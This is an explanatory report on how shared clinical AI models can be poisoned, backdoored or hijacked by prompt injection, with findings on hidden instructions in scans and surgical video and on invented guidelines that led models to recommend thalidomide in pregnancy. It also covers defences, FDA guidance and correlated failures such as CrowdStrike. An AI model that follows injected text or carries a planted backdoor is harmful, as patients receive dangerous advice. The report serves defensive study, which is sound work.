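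Many shared clinical AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages in guidelines or records and adds them to the question. The model receives this text together with its instructions and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text, a weakness that prompt injection exploits.

In *MPIB*, a benchmark of prompt injection in medicine, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) write that clinics increasingly use language models to summarise records, draft instructions for patients, support medication checks and help with preliminary triage. They cite published research for this rather than describing one hospital's system. It is easier to document that clinical researchers share models. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, researchers share pretrained models because training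 one is expensive, and reuse them to extract information from health records and summarise notes. One of these models, GatorTron, was trained on de-identified patient records. A fault in a shared model would reach every project built on it.

The experiments described below all took place in simulations. They measured what models wrote, and no patient received the advice.

### Poisoning the training text

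Language models learn much of their medical knowledge from unchecked web pages. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use for training. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

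TechSpot's *Medical misinformation in AI training data poses significant risks* describes an experiment in which researchers chose three medical topics, to which The Pile contained more than 14 million references, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing false material about them. At first they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text on one topic. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had left alone. The researchers then reduced the amount of false text to find the point at which the harm would stop, but they still saw harm at 0.001%.

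The researchers judged harm by the medical content of the models' answers, and the effect was modest at the lowest dose. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, while the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions. Either figure would matter in a hospital that generates thousands of answers a day, although clinicians would presumably catch some of the errors.

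The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. These benchmarks score answers to a fixed set of questions, and a model can get those right while writing something false in a discharge letter. A hospital that chose its model by benchmark score would therefore have had no sign that the model was poisoned.

The attacker does not need access to the developer's computers. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the study's senior researcher works, someone could hide fake articles in invisible web-page code, timed for when crawlers collect training text. One fabricated study in the research included the claim that surgeons could safely open the skull without anaesthesia.

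### Does a larger model need more poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attacking a larger model, which trains on more text, takes proportionally more poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

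The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, so Alber and colleagues' 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as in the 250 documents.

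When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A hospital or its supplier would use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to clinical notes, often with data that contractors have prepared. Adding clean notes to dilute possible poison may therefore help less than one would expect.

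Souly and colleagues tested no medical task, so their results don't show that 250 documents can plant a false belief about medicine. Their backdoors also worked only when the trigger appeared, and hardly any clean text would have contradicted what the model learned about the trigger. A false claim about a common drug would be contradicted by a great deal of correct text, so the amount of poisoned text needed may depend on how much has been written on the subject. Alber and colleagues' models made errors in response to ordinary questions, which staff might eventually notice, whereas a backdoor that needs a trigger could go unnoticed for years. The trigger could be as specific as the name of a newly licensed drug, though this is an inference, since neither team built such a model.

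One of the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data, and they did not claim to understand why. A hospital therefore could not rely on later updates to remove a backdoor.

An attacker with access to the model file can tamper with the model without changing its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in a model by altering 1.1% of its weights, while preserving its performance on other tasks. Provenance records and signed model files defend against this attack better than checks on the training text, which the attack leaves unchanged.

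### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also tested software to catch the poisoned answers. It compares the model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases, and flags claims that the graph does not support. The software caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about 80% of the warnings were correct, with about 23 harmless passages flagged for every 100 harmful ones screened.

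A larger share of warnings would be false on a ward if harmful content was rarer there than in the test. Staff who see mostly false warnings tend to stop reading them, so the screen might work better on a few high-risk outputs, such as new prescriptions, than on everything the model writes.

The screen is close to the independent check defined in the first section, because it relies on neither the model nor the model's training text. According to NYU Langone, it works with any model and runs on ordinary computers in near-real time. But people build these graphs from the medical literature, which an attacker can also try to corrupt. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigated whether someone could use a language model to write malicious text for that purpose. If the graph and the model both absorb the same fake article, the error will pass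 the check. A hospital could reduce this risk by using a graph built from older or curated sources, but that graph would miss recent findings.

The graph also contains general knowledge rather than facts about the patient. A recommendation may match the graph because the drug treats the disease, even if the patient is allergic to the drug or the dose is ten times too high. Catching those errors requires comparing the recommendation with the patient's record and with dose limits from a separate source.

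### Instructions hidden in medical images

Prompt injection changes a model's input, not its weights. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients, all with a visible and confirmed cancer. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to name the organ but state that it looked healthy. They placed the instruction in the typed question, in the image itself or in the image before it. Some versions used low-contrast or tiny letters that a person would easily overlook.

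Across 594 attacks, every model proved vulnerable. The attacks raised the share of cancers missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The high error rates without an attack show that these general-purpose models were not ready to read scans. Placing the instruction in the preceding image did less harm than the other methods, and low-contrast text worked less well on the Claude models.

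The attacker could tamper with the AI's input without entering the hospital's network. Patients often bring scans from an outside clinic on an unprotected disc, so someone at the clinic could alter an image before the hospital receives it. Clusmann and colleagues also point out that a malicious browser extension could change a question before it reaches an outside AI provider.

A radiologist who looks at the same scan is an independent check, because the cancer is still visible and a hidden instruction does not affect a person. That protection weakens if the hospital uses the model to decide which scans the radiologist reads first. A scan the model labels healthy would move to the end of the queue, and the correct reading might come days late.

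### One surgical assistant, eight tasks

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of one model with several functions in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They tested four models on eight tasks, using 100 short clips of operations and endoscopies. The tasks included finding a sponge, needle or specimen bag that surgeons might otherwise leave inside the patient, detecting bleeding or polyps, recognising the stage of the operation and rating the surgeon's skill. The attacks put false statements into the typed question or into the video, where they lasted anywhere from a moment early or late in the clip to its full length.

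| Model | Accuracy with no attack | False text in the question | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

These figures are averages across all tasks, and the size of the drop varied by task. Brief text did less damage than text that stayed on screen, but it still cut GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy to 44% when it appeared early and 39% when it appeared late. False text could make a model miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. When the text falsely said that clips showed bleeding, Qwen's accuracy on them fell from 70% to 3%. For GPT-o4-mini-high, a caption that imitated the device information on a surgical screen misled the model about real bleeding as often as an obvious overlay did.

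Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Reasoning in steps raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67%, but lowered that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%. The attacked models also got the steps wrong, especially the flow and quantity, so their explanations often supported the false verdict. A surgeon would therefore still need to look at the video to check a compromised model's answer.

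### False evidence in medical advice

Text-only models have the same weakness. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran 12 scenarios three times per model, with and without an injection. In some, the injected text adapted to the patient's situation and promoted red ginseng or an opioid. In the more dangerous ones, it cited invented guidelines and meta-analyses to promote drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

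The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide every time. When the patient later asked about safety, the advice was still unsafe in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. In a smaller test of the thalidomide scenario on more capable models, the attack succeeded in five of five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

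The smaller test assumed that malicious code in the user's browser rewrote the question. An attacker in that position could presumably also rewrite the model's reply directly, so the test is a poor measure of how much danger prompt injection adds on an infected computer. The invented evidence is more worrying because it could also be in a guideline or referral letter that the model retrieves.

A false statement can mislead a model without being an instruction. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) reports a study of nine language models and more than a million prompts, in which models repeated false medical claims from realistic hospital notes. A doctor's honest mistake could spread in the same way.

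### Which defences worked?

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the answer, and combining the two. Only the instruction to behave ethically clearly helped, and only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy had the same weights and read the same image, so the same hidden text could mislead it too.

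*MPIB* tests attacks made through the user's question and through retrieved documents, along with four defences. The first strengthens the standing instructions so that the model ranks them above anything it retrieves. The second uses a smaller model to remove suspicious commands from the question, and the third does the same for retrieved documents. The fourth combines both filters and adjusts how strict they are. Of the 9,697 test items, 1,226 contain an attack, and Lee, Jang and Choi ran them on 13 models. They graded answers from 0 to 4 by severity of harm, because a model can follow a hidden instruction without endangering anyone. They found that a lower rate of successful attacks did not always come with a lower rate of severe harm.

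A later paper, *The Model Knows Better* (2026), compared two of these defences with its own in medical systems where several AI agents exchange messages. The stronger standing instructions and the document filter each changed the share of harmful answers by at most five percentage points, and sometimes raised it. The new defence lowered the share from 27–34% to 12–20%. It relies on the finding that a model that has followed injected text will usually reject that text when asked to judge it against the observations in the case. The software therefore separates observations, such as test results, from interpretations, and checks the interpretations that support a decision.

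This defence is more promising than asking the model to be careful, but at least one answer in nine was still harmful. An attacker can also present a false recommendation as an observation, and *The Model Knows Better* tests this attack. The defence needs some facts that the attacker cannot change. These might be laboratory results that the checker receives directly from the laboratory's system, or an allergy list that only named staff can edit.

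The absolute rates from *MPIB* need some caution. Its document attacks all give the model the poisoned document directly, so the results do not account for the chance that the search program never finds it. *MPIB* uses another language model to grade the answers and counts an answer as unsafe when the grade is unreadable, which happened in about 27% of the attack tests. The grading model's agreement with two clinicians was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement).

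### How far a poisoned model and an injected note travel

A hospital might use one model for triage, note summaries, scan reading and medication advice. If the supplier's training text was poisoned, all four functions use the altered weights, as does every other hospital that bought the same model. Every patient is exposed, although not every answer will be wrong. Alber and colleagues measured harm beyond the poisoned topic, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned fine-tuning and malicious prompts could each manipulate models across prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. Neither study tracked one poisoned model across a hospital's departments. It is unknown whether poisoned text would also change how a model reads scans.

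Now suppose the model is sound, but one patient's referral letter contains hidden text instructing the model to report that the patient has no allergies. The summary function reads the letter and leaves out a penicillin allergy. The medication function also reads the letter and recommends penicillin. Triage uses only today's complaint and vital signs, and the scan function uses only the image, so the letter affects neither.

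The damage can spread when staff save the summary in the record. The summary contains a plausible false sentence about allergies but not the hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing. Any function that later reads the summary receives the false sentence as part of the patient's history. The hospital can interrupt this path by labelling text that the model wrote and by having the medication function take allergies from the original list. The same reasoning applies in the table to a false guideline and an infected workstation. It is based on which functions read which data, and nobody has measured these effects in a working hospital.

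| What the attacker alters | Functions exposed | Patients exposed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared model | All that use the model | All | A knowledge graph, or a model with different training data |
| A guideline in the search library | Those that retrieve it | Everyone whose case calls up the passage | The publisher's original |
| One patient's letter or note | Those that read it, or text copied from it | One | The original allergy list, or the patient |
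| A ward workstation | Those that staff use on it | Patients whom staff treat from it | The same question asked on another computer |

Tampering with the model has the widest reach, but it is not necessarily the most urgent concern. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of how hospitals should manage language models, argues that injection is often more pressing than training-time poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems right for most hospitals, since far more outsiders can send a letter than can alter a supplier's model. The review recommends checking the provenance of retrieved content and sandboxing it, which means isolating it to limit what it can affect.

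Hospitals have a harder time than banks in restricting access. In Zorz's (2026) interview *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven explains that ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift. Clinicians also have "break-glass" access, which lets them open a record in an emergency and have the access audited later. There are good reasons for these arrangements, but they mostly concern reading and updating patient records. Ward nurses don't need to edit the guideline library or replace the model in an emergency, so a hospital can restrict those permissions tightly without delaying care.

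### What the FDA asks of device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, before companies sell them. Its current security guidance is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which it issued in final form in February 2026. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance*, the new edition aligns the guidance with revised quality rules and leaves the core security expectations unchanged.

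Device makers should submit a threat model, a cybersecurity risk assessment, a list of the software components and the results of security testing. They should also submit four descriptions of the design, which the FDA calls architecture views. 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance to Address New Federal Requirements* lists them as the global system view, the multi-patient harm view, the updateability and patchability view, and the security use case views.

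The multi-patient harm view, in which the maker must consider how one incident could injure several people, corresponds most closely to the consequence radius. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices* quotes the agency's example of bedside monitors that all restart at once, leaving too few staff to watch every patient. Hospitals had a similar problem in July 2024, when a faulty security update disabled many computers at once. For a shared AI model, the view would need to include wrong answers as well as outages, because a poisoned model keeps running while it gives bad advice to several wards.

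The maker also has to consider the systems connected to its product. The FDA defines a "medical device system" as the device together with those systems, including hospital networks, other devices and update servers. A guideline library or an outside company's language model seems to fit that definition if the device depends on it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures, and an earlier edition of the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* states that its recommendations are not binding. A maker could therefore describe the shared model accurately in its threat model and still propose a weak safeguard. FDA reviewers would have to decide whether the safeguard was good enough.

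FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products*, finalised in July 2020, covers products that combine at least one device function with at least one "other function" outside the review. It defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product. If a product measures tumours on scans and also drafts letters, the FDA may review the measurement but not the letter drafting. It will still consider whether the letter function could make the measurement less safe or effective, for example by overwriting shared data. The agency recommends separating the functions where possible, which, RAPS reports, can improve risk control, especially for cybersecurity.

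The assessment at the centre of the multiple-function guidance covers how the other functions affect the device function under review. It does not cover errors that travel the other way, such as a wrong measurement that passes into a letter and misleads the patient's family doctor. The maker's general risk analysis may cover those errors.

Some clinical software falls outside the FDA's authority. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Multifunctional Devices* (2020) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act prohibits the agency from directly regulating software functions that are not devices. The Act's exclusions include software for hospital administration, many electronic record systems, and some software that advises clinicians and lets them review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the last exclusion. The scan function on the hospital's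 platform would therefore probably be a device, while the note summaries might not be, even though both use the same model. If a platform has no device function, the multiple-function guidance does not apply, and the hospital may have to trace the shared model's effects itself.

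## Identical copies that fail together: air traffic control, CrowdStrike and AI models

Organisations often protect an important system with a second copy that takes over if the first one stops. This helps when a disk or power supply fails, but both copies run the same software, so a fault in it can stop both. A faulty update can likewise stop many computers that install it. This section starts with two well-documented failures, one in British air traffic control in August 2023 and one in computers running CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024. Neither was an attack or involved wrong advice from an AI model. They are relevant to AI because a hospital that runs two instances of one language model, or a hundred hospitals that rent the same model, also rely on identical copies.

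### One flight plan stops two systems

Airlines must file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace. In Europe, the plan goes to Eurocontrol, which manages the air traffic network and sends the plan to each country on the route. At NATS (En Route), or NERL, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, software works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and passes it to the controllers' workstations. This software failed on 28 August 2023. An independent panel's report for the Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), traced the failure to a single plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

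The plan complied with international rules. As it normally does, Eurocontrol converted it to a European format and added waypoints, the named points that define a route. NERL's software found the waypoint where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the plan the airline had filed. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. That code did appear in the airline's plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

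The software could not process this result, so it disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way. Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived at 08:32. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NERL and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup's main purpose was to cover hardware faults and broken connections.

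Restarting the software did not help, because the message system that supplied the plans kept each one in a queue until the software confirmed processing it. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so the software received it and shut down again each time it reconnected. NERL's engineers knew both systems well but the link between them less well, and they did not contact the supplier until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier estimated that it then took less than 30 minutes to identify the solution, which was to move the plan out of the queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it stopped.

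In the meantime, staff entered flight data by hand at seven terminals. They could process about 60 plans an hour, less than a tenth of the 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers still had stored data for the next four hours of flights, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed routes and speeds. NERL and Eurocontrol restricted departures from 11:00 and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the fallback kept flights safe despite its low capacity.

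The panel concluded that the system should have set the faulty plan aside and continued with the others. NERL disagreed, because the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. The supplier added that losing a plan can corrupt later messages that amend it. These are reasonable objections to letting the primary skip a plan, but they are weaker for the backup, because the primary's failure is good evidence that the plan may be the problem. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have prevented data that had already stopped the primary from reaching the backup.

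In June 2024, NERL tested the original 2018 version of the software on the same plan. That version also lacked the rule for duplicate waypoint names that NERL had specified and the supplier had missed. However, it had a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical result, sent the plan to a person and let the software continue processing other plans. The supplier rewrote much of the software in 2021 to accommodate a change in Scottish-controlled airspace, and the new version lacked this check. Judging by the 2024 test, a backup using the 2018 version would probably have kept running after receiving the plan, although it might not have worked with the new airspace. The panel did not propose such a backup.

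The panel found that cyber security played little part in the failure. But the flight plan came from outside NERL and broke no rules, so someone who knew about the fault could presumably have filed a similar one on purpose. The attacker would have needed a route with an unusual combination of waypoints but no access to NERL's computers, and a second copy of the software would not have stopped the attack.

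### A CrowdStrike update reaches millions of computers

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so a serious error there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor with new code and AI models. Between releases, it sends small files that specify what suspicious behaviour the existing code should look for. One of these files caused the failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that the files are separate from the sensor's AI.

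The problem began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For five months this made no difference, because every detection rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. One of two new rules sent on 19 July required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

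CrowdStrike had tested the feature several times, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field. A stress test had the same gap because it used a rule meant to match every possible value. Before release, a program called the Content Validator compared the new rules with the definition, which wrongly said there would be 21 inputs, and approved them. The validator was not an independent check because the rules relied on the same definition. CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had run the new rule in an actual sensor, and it now tests every new rule before release.

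Microsoft's hardware quality programme certifies each new version of the Windows sensor, and CrowdStrike tests it with the latest content files available at the time. This outside certification therefore does not cover a file that CrowdStrike writes five months later. Similarly, changing an AI model's standing instructions or adding a guideline to its library may change the behaviour that the organisation tested, even though the code and weights stay the same.

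CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before. Recovery took days even though the cause was known, partly because many organisations had to restore machines by hand.

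Hospitals were among the customers. On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) described effects that ranged from almost none to delayed procedures, cancellations and patients sent elsewhere. Some hospitals were also affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down. A 2025 study by Tully and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* found network disruptions at 759 hospitals, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. That count does not measure how many patients were harmed.

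Executives at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, told Healthcare Brew that a big part of preparing for the next outage is updating the procedures for working on paper when electronic records are unavailable. Hospitals can practise these procedures in planned drills. The same drills would help staff prepare for the failure of a shared AI model, provided they can tell when it has failed.

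CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company and an outside reviewer found no way for an attacker to exploit the bug. The update channel is a separate concern, because someone who gained control of it could presumably have sent a harmful file to the same computers. The incident shows how widely the damage from such an attack could spread, but not how likely an attack is.

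### Do separately written programs fail separately?

If identical software fails together, an obvious remedy is to have different teams write separate versions. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. With three versions, two correct programs can outvote a faulty one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost limited the idea mainly to safety-critical systems, because writing N versions costs about N times as much as one. Language models have now made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun experimenting with the method again.

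Voting works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked alone and did not discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million.

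The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input. That is about ten times the 126 or so such tests that their individual failure rates would have produced if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than average. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about once every three million tests. Instead, program 20 failed all 323 of the tests that program 8 failed. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so the two did not necessarily give the same wrong answer. But whenever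 program 8 failed, an engineer checking it against program 20 would not have had a fully correct set of results for comparison.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. When testing whether three points lay on a straight line, some programmers checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. The specification did not cause either mistake. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

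The experiment is limited because the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the writers had little professional experience, and they all solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work strongly enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but had not claimed that it was useless. They also concluded that users need to account for errors the versions have in common.

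It is hard to test whether two very reliable programs fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs, so engineers would need several hundred million tests to confirm it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, at the reliability that life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and that the assumption is not self-evident either.

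Different versions can still be useful when the system can respond safely to disagreement between them. Knight and Leveson mention two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps. The system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much, and the crew can continue the flight and land without it. Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red when the two disagreed. Neither system has to determine which program is right, but neither can detect a mistake that both programs make.

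NERL backs up its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft, with different software. It told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second version was the main obstacle to doing this elsewhere. Neither NERL nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that did it for flight plans. The panel asked NERL to review its policy and explain which systems have this protection. A second program would probably have helped in August 2023, since to fail too, it would have had to mishandle the same rare combination of waypoints and also respond by shutting down. But duplicate names are an awkward case that two teams might both overlook.

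### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A hospital might buy a second AI model from another company to check the first. Suppose each model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the software alerts a doctor whenever their answers differ. If the models' errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If the second model instead repeats 60% of the first model's errors, the software will not detect the error in 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%, of cases, which is twelve times as many.

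| Outcome | Independent errors | B repeats 60% of A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Only A wrong (doctor alerted) | 4.75% | 2% |
| Only B wrong (doctor alerted) | 4.75% | 2% |
| Both wrong (error may pass) | 0.25% | 3% |

The models in the second pair disagree in 4% of cases instead of 9.5%, so doctors receive fewer alerts and may conclude that the models are more reliable, even though their accuracy has not changed. The correlated check still catches 40% of A's errors, but this corresponds to the first section's beta factor being about 0.6, far above the 0.1 that engineers would consider high.

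*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using three datasets that covered 349, 71 and 20 models. The first two contained answers to multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards, and the third contained assessments of résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

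That 60% is a share of the cases where A and B are both wrong, while the 60% in the example above is the share of all A's errors that B repeats. To convert one to the other, the hospital needs to know how often B is wrong when A is. If B is wrong in half of those cases, and gives the same wrong answer as A in 60% of that half, it repeats 30% of A's errors, and 1.5% of all cases contain an undetected error. That is half the figure in the table, but still six times the figure for independent errors.

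Models with shared characteristics, such as the same developer or a similar architecture, had more errors in common. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is understandable because Meta built one on a version of the other. But Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so a buyer who chose them to get independent opinions would have had no warning that their errors overlapped.

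More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This can offset the benefit of better models. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses two models, A and B, that are each wrong in 5% of cases. B repeats 30% of A's errors, so an error gets past both models in 1.5% of cases. If the hospital upgrades to models that are each wrong in only 3% of cases, but B now repeats 60% of A's errors, that share rises to 1.8%. A hospital should therefore measure the overlap again after it upgrades.

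*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, which the test results alone can't distinguish from errors by the models. But where the models are wrong, a hospital that polled more of them would only become more confident in the same wrong answer.

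Results from September 2026 suggest that how often two models fail together depends heavily on which two are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each model answered every question five times, giving 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairings in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs of models.

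The same measure, calculated from the table, is 3 ÷ 7 (about 43%) for the model that repeats 60% of the errors and 0.25 ÷ 9.75 (about 2.6%) for the independent one. The real pairs covered about the same range as these invented ones. The comparison is rough, because the measure also depends on how often each model is wrong, and a hard question can lead several models to the same plausible wrong answer. The researchers therefore also used the other models' wrong answers to calculate how much agreement to expect from a pair.

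None of these studies tested models on a hospital's patients or a grid operator's contingency lists, and multiple-choice questions make agreement easy to count. An organisation can run its own small test on past cases with known answers. In 1,000 cases, a model that is wrong 5% of the time makes about 50 errors. A checker with the same error rate would repeat two or three of them if its errors were independent, or about 30 if it shared 60% of the model's errors. A thousand cases are enough to tell these apart, but not to find a shared error that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

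Such a test is also weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker can look for inputs that fool both models, such as the tampered referral letter in the hospital example. For serious decisions, a better second check is a system that works differently from a language model, such as a simple program that engineers can verify.

### Staged release, rollback and version pinning

Organisations can also use staged releases to avoid giving every copy the same fault at once. The supplier first sends an update to a small group of computers, called canaries. If the canaries keep working for a set time, the update goes to a larger group, or ring, and then to the next. If they fail, the supplier stops the release and rolls the computers back to the previous version.

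After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its content files in stages. New rules now go through canary testing and then to successive groups of computers, called rings, with a waiting period after each step while the company collects data from the computers. Customers can also choose where and when to install the files. With a first ring of 1%, a file like the one released on 19 July would have crashed about 80,000 computers instead of 8 million, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. A rollback may not fix the computers that have already crashed, because a computer stuck in a reboot loop may be unable to download the old file.

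A canary release reveals crashes much more easily than bad advice. Suppose an update doubles a model's rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 answers to 2 in 1,000. If experts check 1,000 answers from the canary release, they should expect two errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. If they check 20,000, they should expect about 40 instead of 20, which is hard to dismiss. A hospital would need a long trial or many reviewers to check that many answers. Even then, the trial could miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared.

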